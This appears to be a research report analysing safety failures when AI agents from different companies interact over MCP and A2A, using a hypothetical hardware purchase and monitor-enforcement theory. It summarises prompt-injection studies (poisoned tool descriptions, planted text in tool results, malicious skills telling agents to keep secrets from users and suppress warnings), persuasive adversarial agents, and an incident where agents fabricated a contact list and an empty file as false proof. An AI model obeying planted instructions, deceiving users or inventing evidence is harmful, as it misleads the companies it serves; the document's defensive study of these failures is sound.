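The table sorts the main safety provisions by how strictly the protocols require them. Quoted words are the specification's key words. The A2A rows are based on Ghumare, Google Cloud and the vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

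| Provision | Required | Recommended | Left to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool annotations (MCP) | Clients "MUST" treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | | Whether to publish them, and which servers to trust |
| Consent (MCP) | Nothing in capitals | A person "SHOULD" be able to deny calls, and clients "SHOULD" ask before sensitive operations | What counts as sensitive, and what happens when nobody is present |
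| Access and credentials (MCP) | Servers "MUST" control access, and clients "MUST NOT" reuse credentials with a different authorization server | Authorization servers "SHOULD" identify themselves in their responses | What each caller may do |
| Approval during a task (A2A) | An agent must not treat the pause itself as permission | Credentials travel outside the conversation | Which actions need approval, and from whom |
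| Signed agent cards (A2A) | The method of signing, for owners who sign | Clients verify signatures | Whether to sign, and which signers to trust |
| Cancellation (A2A) | The form of the request | | Whether to support it, and what to do about work already done |

The protocol's designers argued over the annotations and settled on a weak safety provision. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behavior: whether it changes anything, whether the changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. If C publishes no hints, A's client should assume the worst on all four.

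When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the post, annotations "aren't enforcement", so a server can label a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files.

Many servers publish no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. Developers of autonomous agents often find confirmation prompts disruptive and rely on isolating the agent instead. Large companies want more labels than MCP has, and several proposals for new ones are in draft.

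Authorization is more developed. An authorization server checks who a caller is and issues a credential that other services accept. The July revision ties each credential to the server that issued it, so a client cannot present it to a different authorization server by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that authorization decisions often depend on trust between several systems and organizations, because one call can involve a user, a host, several MCP servers, several authorization servers and the databases behind them. Akamai, which sells security products, says the revision removes some serious risks, including session hijacking, but warns that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Akamai has something to gain from this warning, but the MCP text supports it. For example, the advice on how a server should protect stored data, such as a shopping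 basket, is explicitly not binding.

Signed agent cards protect against forgery. Without a signature, someone who can alter B's card could change the address in it and receive the messages that A meant for B. To prevent this, B's software puts the card's contents into a fixed order and spacing, so that both companies work from exactly the same text, and signs that text with a private key. A's client rebuilds the text, fetches B's public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address since B signed, the check fails.

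A valid signature does not settle whether A should deal with the signer, because an impostor can write its own card and sign it with its own key. Ghumare therefore tells developers to verify the signature first and then judge whether they would delegate work to the organization that holds the key. The signature is also not evidence of how the agent will behave.

### Who decides what the protocols contain

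MCP and A2A each began at a single company and now belong to the same foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic donated MCP to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The MCP project announced the move on December 9, 2025, and said the aim was vendor-neutral governance. Google released A2A in April 2025 and also gave it to the Linux Foundation. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki, dates that donation to June 2025 and version 1.0 to March 12, 2026. Ghumare reports that by September 2026 A2A's governance had moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, and that its technical steering group publishes its meetings.

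Anyone can suggest a change to MCP, but one of the project's working groups or the Core Maintainers must sponsor the proposal. The Core Maintainers review proposals and help decide which ones enter the next release. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that they also wrote the current plan for the protocol, together with other maintainers and the working groups. The group working on annotations includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both hosts and servers, so they have reasons to care about both sides of a call. Businesses that only use agents, such as Company A, can join the discussion but are less likely to have staff for it.

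In November 2026 the maintainers moved to two releases a year and set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next one. They stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release. In the last month they allow only critical security fixes and corrections to serious defects, after a full vote. A company that found a gap in the approval rules in late January 2027 would therefore wait until the September release, unless the maintainers treated the gap as a critical security problem. Features the maintainers want to retire stay in the specification for at least twelve months. These rules give developers stability, but they make it slow to correct a hazard through the specification.

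New versions also take time to spread. Ghumare notes that version 1.0 of A2A broke every program that read messages in the previous format, and that the official JavaScript toolkit added support for it four months later.

### Does a standards body design the control structure?

The people who write the protocols design part of the control structure, because they decide which channels exist between companies. When MCP's maintainers stopped servers from sending unprompted requests, they removed a way for C to influence A's agent. A2A's designers chose opaque execution, which limits the feedback every client receives. Some rules also assign responsibilities, as a safety engineer would. MCP, for example, requires servers to limit the rate of calls, even if their owners would not have thought of it.

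The foundation has no way to find out whether companies follow those rules. Violations of the message format show up at once, but other violations can go unnoticed. In web connections, for example, an MCP client has to reject a tool whose definition contains an invalid header label, so the server loses that client as a user of the tool. By contrast, if C's server doesn't validate inputs or control access as required, A's client may still receive a normal result. The A2A project's testing kit and MCP's conformance scores have the same limit, because they check how software libraries handle the protocol. A company can build on a library with a perfect score and still let its agent approve everything.

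In Leveson's aviation example, a regulator sets requirements, receives reports from below and can act on them. The foundation also sets requirements, but the companies that adopt them decide how to comply. MCP's maintainers seem comfortable with this division. Their guidance on annotations distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them, and places contracts in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the agent. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish the substrate, meaning the medium that links agents, such as a network or protocol, from infrastructure that someone may build on top of it, such as identity registries, shared logs, reputation systems and payment systems.

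The foundation is best understood as the designer of the channels. The owners design the controllers at each end, and nobody checks the two controllers together.

A standard could require every binding order to carry proof of current approval in a fixed format. B's software could then reject an order without the proof as malformed, without knowing A's internal rules. That would turn part of a safety constraint into a format rule, which is the kind of rule standards bodies enforce well. Neither MCP nor A2A does this for purchases. According to Ghumare, Google Cloud and PayPal are developing payment authorization beside A2A rather than inside it.

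### How many organizations the rules reach

A protocol's provisions protect only the companies that use it correctly, and few still seem to do so with A2A. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (August 2026) found 65 organizations with a public agent card, but a client following the standard could read only ten of the cards. The survey rated those ten organizations lower for the general maturity of their programming interfaces than 41 that had got the card wrong, so experience with ordinary web services evidently doesn't guarantee a correct card.

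The change of format may explain some of the errors. Version 1.0 replaced the single address on the card with a list of interfaces, so a strict reader would reject a card written in 2025 and never updated. The count also leaves out companies that use A2A privately, and a published card does not show that anyone has sent the agent work. Even so, the small number fits what firms told Reid and colleagues, which was that they seldom connected agents on purpose.

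In late 2026, a prospective supplier to Company A most likely has no readable agent card. If A's agent then negotiates by email or through a website, it has no task states, approval pause or standard request to cancel.

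## How can two organizations' agents cause harm when each follows its own rules?

The hardware purchase can go wrong even if the software at all three companies works as its owner specified. Company A's agent can obey its spending rule and still overspend, and B's agent can correctly process an acceptance that A never meant to give. A full STPA of the purchase would need an analyst who can examine all three companies' systems. Nobody in the example can do that, but imagining such an analyst helps show what A and B would each miss on their own.

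### Losses and hazards

Company A does not want to pay for hardware it has not approved, or to receive its hardware too late. Company B does not want to ship goods for an order that A then disputes. A would also rather hide its limit, and B its lowest price.

Three states of the system could lead to these losses:

1. **Unauthorized order:** a binding order exists that A's current spending limit does not cover.
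2. **Mismatched terms:** A and B have different terms on record for the same order.
3. **Outside instructions:** an agent is following instructions from someone who has no authority over it.

Three safety constraints follow from the hazards. An order may become binding only if A's limit covers it at that moment. Both companies must have the same terms on record before the order binds them. An agent must not follow instructions from someone with no authority over it, or pass those instructions to another company's agent. An analysis of one purchase will miss harms that only many agents together can cause, such as sellers' agents settling on high prices or buyers' agents exhausting a shared resource.

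### The control structure as each company sees it

Company A's analysts would draw the manager at the top, setting a limit in the permission system. The purchasing agent sits below and can look up the limit there. It also sends queries to C's tool and exchanges offers with B's agent, which they would draw as an empty box at the edge.

In B's drawing, a sales manager gives the sales agent its price rules and the power to make commitments. The agent sends orders to B's order system, which holds each one for an hour and then releases the stock. Here A's agent is the empty box. Company C does not appear, because B does not know that A's agent consults a price tool.

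The table combines the two drawings. The last three rows are links that neither company has but that would carry the feedback needed to enforce the constraints.

| Link | What it carries | In A's drawing | In B's drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's manager to A's permission system | The spending limit | Yes | No |
| A's permission system to A's agent | The limit, if the agent asks | Yes | No |
| C's tool to A's agent | Prices and any accompanying text | Yes | No |
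| A's agent to B's agent, and back | Offers, acceptances, task states | Yes | Yes |
| B's manager to B's agent | Price rules, power to make commitments | No | Yes |
| B's agent to B's order system | Orders to record | No | Yes |
| A's permission system to B's order system | Whether the current limit covers the order | Missing | Missing |
| B's order system to A's permission system | The terms B is about to record | Missing | Missing |
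| C's tool to B's agent | Which text in A's messages came from C | Missing | Missing |

Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which missing feedback caused damage that looked like an equipment fault. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as the aircraft comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without that signal, the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Adding the missing feedback was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots. Similarly, a better language model for A's agent would not supply B's order system with A's limit.

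### Six unsafe control actions

The table is a selection from the two drawings that covers all four ways in which a control action can be unsafe.

| Control action | Kind | Unsafe when | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's permission system does not suspend the agent's power to accept offers | Missing | The manager has lowered the limit during the negotiation | Unauthorized order |
| A's agent accepts an offer | Wrongly given | The price is $15,000 and the limit is now $10,000 | Unauthorized order |
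| A's agent releases C's price report to B's agent | Wrongly given | The report contains planted instructions | Outside instructions |
| B's agent records a binding order | Wrongly given | A's agent meant only that it had a budget | Mismatched terms |
| B's agent schedules shipment for the day of the deadline | Mistimed: too late | A needs the servers to have arrived by then | Mismatched terms |
| B's order system holds the order for an hour | Wrong duration: too short | Nobody at A reads the confirmation until the next morning | Unauthorized order |

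Company A issues three of these actions and Company B the other three, so each company's analysts would probably find only their own. B's analysts would also struggle to fill in the third column. B's actions are all routine and become unsafe because of facts about A, such as what its agent meant or when someone there reads email. B could list these possibilities in general terms, but it could not tell whether any of them applied to a particular order.

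Three loss scenarios account for most of the table.

### The limit changes during the negotiation

On Monday, A's agent looks up its spending limit, which is $20,000, and starts bargaining. On Wednesday the manager corrects the limit to $10,000. On Thursday B's agent offers the servers for $15,000, and A's agent accepts. B's agent records the order, and an hour later the warehouse releases the servers.

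Suppose A's rule was that its agent must check the limit before negotiating and never exceed it. The agent checked, then stayed within the $20,000 limit in its process model, which nothing had updated. The permission system had the correct limit and would have supplied it on request. The manager could reasonably assume that the change had taken effect, since the system had accepted it. B's agent had no information about any limit and had received a properly formatted acceptance from an authenticated buyer. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software gave a command that was right according to its information, but that information no longer matched the situation.

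The mistake can spread in both companies. If A's agent has delegated part of the work, the agent doing that part may also have the old figure. Reid and colleagues point out that in long chains of delegation, a change of permission has to interrupt agents that are already working, because a check at the start of the task will not catch a later change. On B's side, the order may lead to further commitments that A does not know about and cannot reverse, such as buying parts from B's own supplier. When both sides are automated, all of this can happen before a person at either company looks at the deal.

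A warning to the agent might not be enough. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares the causes of human error with weaknesses in agents built on generative AI. One weakness is a tendency to ignore new information in favor of what the model already holds. For example, an agent may name a basketball player's former team despite having access to more recent information. Another is that an agent can lose track of earlier instructions when it has too much text to process. After several days of negotiation, A's agent might therefore have the new limit in its working text and still bargain as if it had the old one.

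The evidence for this scenario is thin. Reid and colleagues do not report how often agents act on permissions that have changed, and Bellay and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. But the scenario requires only that a permission change after an agent has checked it, so it probably happens in some negotiations that last several days.

### A word with two meanings

In another version of the purchase, A's limit stays the same. A's agent writes that the purchase is "authorized" and gives the 30th as its "deadline". At A, "authorized" means a manager has approved a budget and the agent may negotiate. At B, it means the buyer has accepted the offer. A uses "deadline" for the day the servers must arrive, while B uses it for the last day to ship them. B's agent therefore records a binding order and books a truck for the 30th.

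Reid and colleagues use the same two words as examples of terms whose meanings can differ between organizations even when their agents exchange information in a fixed format. They call the resulting failure silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation and neither detects an error.

A fixed format does prevent some misunderstandings. In an invented example from the same report, an employee asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the departure airport field would have been blank and the booking agent would have asked for it. But a form cannot help in the same way if A's agent enters "yes" in the "authorized" field, because the field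 is complete and both companies' software accepts it.

The same kind of misunderstanding can occur between a person and a machine. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot meant to fire the missile he had selected, but the software treated his command as a request to fire whichever missile had the best shot.

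Unlike that software, language-model agents can ask what a word means, but they don't always do so. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and coauthors which found that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, including not asking for clarification, withholding information, drifting away from the task and acting inconsistently with stated reasoning. Reid and colleagues cite the study when discussing systems with one owner, whose agents can at least share instructions and definitions. Agents from separate companies would probably do no better, but the study does not measure that.

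A dishonest counterparty could also use an ambiguous word on purpose and later call it a misunderstanding, and Company A would have difficulty telling this from an honest mistake. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, lists such differences in meaning as something an attacker could exploit. Reid and colleagues mention a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70 percent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. A sales negotiation is a different setting, but the result suggests that agents are poor at noticing when a partner is misleading them.

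### Instructions hidden in a price report

In the third scenario, someone inserts text addressed to AI agents into the data that Company C's price tool returns. This person could be an intruder or one of C's data suppliers, and C may not know about it. When A's agent looks up a price, it reads the inserted text along with the numbers. The agent then attaches the price report to its next message to support a lower offer, so B's agent reads the text too. B's login checks correctly confirm that the message came from A.

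Each program still followed its owner's rules. C's server returned a result in the format it had declared, A's agent gave evidence for its offer, and B's agent read what a buyer had sent. Depending on the planted text, either agent might reveal its company's negotiating position or change a delivery address. A's agent can also forward the planted instructions without following them, so A may see nothing unusual in its own agent's behavior.

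In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested in the laboratory whether a tool's owner can steer an agent through instructions hidden in the tool's description, which the agent reads before it uses any tool. They collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote poisoned descriptions for fake tools. They gave each model the real tools, a fake one and an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the model called a real tool in the harmful way that the fake tool's description specified, whether or not it used the fake tool.

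Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average, with a high of 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, explicitly refused fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. Most of the failed attacks did not work because the model ignored the planted text. In almost a fifth of the failures, the model called the fake tool. The researchers did not count this as a success, even though the tool's description had influenced the model.

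The most successful attacks, with a 46.7 percent success rate, changed one of the tool's inputs, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for a model to detect because the action still matches what the user asked for. In the purchase, the equivalent would be a correct order with the wrong delivery address.

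More capable models were often more vulnerable. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, lets users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the attack's success rate rose from 14 to 42 percent for the smallest version and from 17 to 51 percent for the largest. The researchers attribute this to the attack exploiting a model's skill at following instructions.

These figures don't transfer directly to the scenario. The models are now old, and the researchers planted all the malicious text themselves. They recorded which tools a model tried to call but didn't measure any resulting damage. Most importantly, they tested tool descriptions, whereas C's planted text is in a tool's results. When Wang and colleagues moved malicious text from a benchmark of poisoned results into descriptions, it almost never succeeded. They suspect that a result influences the model more because it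 is the newest text the model has read, while an instruction in a description needs to specify when the model should act on it. If they are right, planted text in C's price report might not need such careful wording, but their experiments did not test this.

Attackers can also target skills, the packages of instructions that teach an agent a new task. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) presents an attack framework that relies on coding agents treating examples in a skill's documentation as trusted code to imitate. Reid and colleagues report that the attacks regularly got past both the models' safety training and the surrounding software's defenses on four major agent frameworks.

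Fewer studies cover the step from A's agent to B's. Reid and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari (2024), who use the term "prompt infection" for planted text that makes each agent pass it on to the next. None of these experiments traced instructions from one company's tool through a second company's agent to a third company.

### False claims and persuasive agents

C's tool could also cause harm without giving any commands. If it reports a false market price, A's agent may repeat the price convincingly enough for B's agent to accept it. Several experiments have measured how one mistaken or hostile agent affects a group, usually by having language models debate test questions.

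Reid and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kraidia and coauthors in which one persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and shifted more than 30 percent of the group toward a false answer.

An earlier experiment, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found a similar range. Three agents debated for three rounds. Each agent answered a question alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own. The majority answer at the end became the group's answer. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer, instructed it to persuade the others, and reminded it after each round not to change its mind. They tested five models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary reduced the group's accuracy by between 10 and almost 40 percent, and adding agents or rounds did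 little to help.

Part of that reduction occurs because the adversary has one of the three votes and always uses it for a wrong answer, so the group can reach a correct majority only if both other agents are right. The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary has its vote in both. For GPT-3.5, the group's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the subject. For GPT-4o, the change ranged from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise, and agreement with the adversary declined on all four subjects. Company A therefore has reason to care which model B uses, but it cannot learn this from A2A.

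An agent can also mislead others without trying to. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three-agent debates in which some agents received a false passage but were not told to deceive anyone. On one set of 382 questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, when one agent was misinformed, and by 17 to 23 points when all three were. The smaller drop is fairly reassuring, since the other two agents limited the damage. The larger drop is more relevant if B's agent also gets its prices from C, because then neither agent would have an independent price to check against.

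Agents that discuss an answer may also become less useful as checks on each other. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often abandoned a correct answer after reading another agent's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them.

*Who Convinced Whom* (2026) measures the loss of independence by comparing agents that debated with agents that reconsidered their answers without debate. Debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote for two of the three models tested, with an inconclusive result for the third. But it also made the agents more likely to choose the same wrong answer unanimously. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10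 for those that didn't debate. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, three agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent voters, so the debaters' correlation was above 0.9.

Separate models also make some of the same mistakes without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and coauthors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement between A's and B's agents on a product specification, for example, is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than agreement between two people who checked it separately.

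In all of these debates, unlike in a purchase, the agents were supposed to find the right answer together. B's agent has a reason to doubt a buyer who claims that the market price is low, so it may be harder to persuade about money. It has less reason to doubt claims about facts that neither side is bargaining over, such as which memory modules fit a server.

### What has happened in deployment

Malicious skills are the clearest case from outside the laboratory. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills containing 632 vulnerabilities. Of these, 532 were in the natural-language documentation that users and agents read, whereas conventional software attacks would hide them in code. The attackers used false urgency, coercive language and instructions to keep secrets from the user. Some skills manipulated the agent into suppressing security warnings. These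 figures cover published skills and don't show how many people installed them or suffered a loss.

Poisoned skills could also affect tools like C's. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 6 percent of the tools available through MCP servers in early 2025 and 62 percent a year later, with coding agents writing most of them. If C used a coding agent with a malicious skill to build its price tool, the planted text could reach A and B without anyone attacking C directly. This is an inference from two separate findings, and neither study reports such a case.

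Attackers have also posted instructions for other people's agents in public places, including Moltbook, a social network for agents. False information can also spread between agents without an attacker. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

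AI Village has a single operator, which could see the shared files and eventually intervened. If the invented list had passed between Company A and Company B, each would have had a record of receiving it but not of where it came from.

The sources report no real purchase that went wrong in any of the three ways described here. The main reason may be that companies still rarely connected agents by design in mid-2026, so there were few opportunities. Among the internal systems that Reid and colleagues heard about, the exceptions were mostly coding tools that start several worker agents, and agents that happened to meet in shared documents, calendars or code. Some customer-facing systems combined several agents, but often only one was active at a time and it received the whole earlier conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

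Their account is based on conversations with a small group of people in industry. They also warn that AI incident databases contain mainly harms that became public, while companies discover many failures internally and have a reputational reason not to report them. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such purchases would be safe.

### The constraints that nobody could enforce

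Leveson and Thomas use air travel to explain why some systems need a controller above their members. If airlines chose their own times and routes, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, even though each schedule made sense for its own airline. Air traffic control prevents this because it can see all the flights and has the authority to delay some of them. A, B and C have no comparable controller above them.

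After the limit changed, the $15,000 order violated the constraint that an order may become binding only if A's limit covers it at that moment. A's permission system held the limit, but B's order system determined when the order became binding. A second lookup by A's agent would have stopped this order, but it could not have caught a change made between the acceptance and B's recording of the order. B could not check the limit because it had no access to it. A could enforce most of the constraint, but no controller could enforce all of it.

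The misunderstanding about "authorized" and "deadline" violated the constraint that both companies must have the same terms on record. Neither company could enforce much of this constraint. Each could confirm that its own record was complete, and both records would have passed that check. To find the difference, someone had to compare the two records and know what each company meant by its words, but no controller had access to both records.

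For the planted instructions, the constraint was that an agent must not follow instructions from someone with no authority over it or pass them to another company's agent. Each company could enforce this at its own boundary, though the laboratory results suggest that it could not rely on the agent's model to do so. Nobody could enforce it along the whole route, because A had no authority over C's server and B could not tell that part of A's message had originated with C. Even after C found and removed the planted text, it could not recall the copies that A's agent had already sent.

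## Which safety constraints can one organization enforce alone?

Company A could have stopped the $15,000 order before its agent accepted the offer, but not afterwards. Which constraints an organization can enforce alone depends on the information it has at the decisive moment and the actions it can block.

An enforcement point sits between an agent and the outside world and checks each action before it takes effect. A constraint is local if one organization's enforcement point has enough information to recognize an approaching violation and can block the action that would complete it. A constraint is joint if its violation depends on the combined actions of several organizations' agents, so that no single enforcement point meets both conditions.

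"A's agent must not send an acceptance above the current limit" is a local constraint, while "A and B must have the same terms on record" is joint. Some constraints are neither, such as "A's agent must not tell B anything false." Compliance depends only on A's agent, but A has no check that can recognize every false statement.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program's steps as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do later. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". More precisely, every run that breaks the rule must reach a step after which no continuation could make the run acceptable.

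A monitor can enforce a monthly spending cap of $10,000 by stopping the payment that would take the total over the cap. It cannot enforce the rule "B eventually ships every order that A has paid for". However long A has waited, B might still ship tomorrow, so B has not definitely broken the rule at any step. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still stop working altogether.

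Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. If B must ship by the 30th, the violation happens at midnight, and no monitor can keep time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation is completed by an action it can block. One of the paper's examples bans logins for three time units after a system failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the ban by blocking the logins. It can't enforce a rule that the system must answer each request within three time units, because the passage of time completes the violation.

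Most parts of a system cannot block a change of permission either, but Basin and colleagues point out that these parts can still allow or refuse their own actions according to the current permissions. Company A's enforcement point, for example, cannot and should not stop the manager from lowering the limit, but it can hold back an acceptance that the new limit doesn't cover. A can at best observe B recording an order.

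A monitor also has to cover every route to the action it controls, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file does nothing if the program can send messages in a way the rule's author overlooked. If A checks only acceptances sent over A2A and its agent can also accept by email, the agent can exceed the limit without triggering the check.

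*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. If the facts about each action are available and correct, a check before each call can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. It can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, because nobody can take a payment back once the agent has made it, and blocking payments in advance would also stop those that the other side would have confirmed. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is the kind of rule a check can enforce, but a classifier has to decide what counts as personal data, and classifiers make mistakes.

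### From hazards to rules: a calendar agent

STPA can help a company find the rules that its enforcement point should apply. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools that list events, change an event and send email. In one example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent discloses the appointment in its email to the colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

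The analysis starts with the people whom the agent affects. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a delay is also a loss. Doshi and colleagues ask which behaviors of the system could cause each loss, then write a requirement against each:

1. Notification emails contain only the event's essential details, such as its time and location, and no private information unless the user has explicitly authorized it.
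2. Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A language model can interpret these sentences, but ordinary software cannot check them, so Doshi and colleagues translate them into rules about tool calls. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. An event's details are private from anyone who doesn't attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must leave out whatever is private from its recipient. The notification requirement becomes a rule about order. One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

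Software independent of the agent should enforce both rules, in four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses unacceptable actions | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires certain actions | An email to each attendee must follow a change |
| Allowlist | Lets safe actions through without asking | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval |
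| Confirmation | Asks the user about ambiguous or high-stakes actions | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Schneider's theory suggests that monitors can enforce the blocklist tier well but have more difficulty with the mustlist tier. A monitor can block every other tool until the emails have gone out, but it cannot make the agent write them. To guarantee the notification, the software would have to send the emails itself.

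The data-flow rule is also stricter than the requirement behind it. Schneider explains that a monitor can't enforce "no information leaks" exactly, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Mechanisms that prevent leaks therefore also forbid some harmless actions. For example, Doshi and colleagues' most cautious option blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent has to list events to find a clash, so this rule would also stop it from notifying anybody. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or requiring confirmation only for recipients outside the company.

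All of this depends on the software having information about which data are private and what each tool can do. MCP's existing annotations are optional, so Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers supply mandatory labels covering at least a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The software could then stop data labeled "private" from reaching a tool labeled as writing to outside systems, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure". A company can probably rely on the labels of its own tools, but not necessarily on another company's. The idea has some support in industry. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or similar features, including a draft on trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI wrote after finding gaps in MCP in production.

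Doshi and colleagues verified a formal model of this arrangement but have not tested a deployed system. They described the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a logical modeling language with a program that searches for counterexamples. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants, were still possible.

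The search is exhaustive only up to a fixed size, so it could miss a violation that needs a longer sequence. The model also takes the labels and the tools' behavior as given. It therefore gives good evidence that the rules are consistent and work as intended, but no evidence that real labels will be accurate or that a real agent will be unable to bypass the checks. Doshi and colleagues left the software that would intercept real tool calls for future work.

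### Fixed rules compared with a model's judgment

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later examined 126 requirements for customer service agents, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Program code could enforce 93 of them (74 percent), and all but five of those needed only simple checks. For example, before canceling a ticket, the software can check that the person asking owns it.

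Agents broke the enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 percent of tasks when the requirements appeared only in their instructions. The fixed rules eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal gives the agent clear feedback and a chance to try something permitted.

The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that software can check. For example, the airline agent's instructions forbid it to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Software cannot judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation".

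These agents had narrow jobs and few tools, which makes rules easier to list in advance. A language model also wrote the medical requirements, partly with an automated version of STPA. A purchasing agent that bargains in ordinary language would probably have more requirements that need interpretation.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. In tests on agents built on five Qwen models, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. Here too, task success did not change significantly when the software told the agent which rule it had broken. For four of the five models, agents completed more tasks with this explanation than with a bare refusal.

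The cost can be much higher if a second model has to judge each call. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes under each of three conditions: no judge, a strict judge and a lenient one.

| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The lenient judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The agent finished only a quarter of its tasks even with no judge, so the exact figures may not carry over to a stronger agent. Still, a company has good reason to use fixed rules wherever it can state them and to keep model judges for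 the rest.

### Other measures a company can take alone

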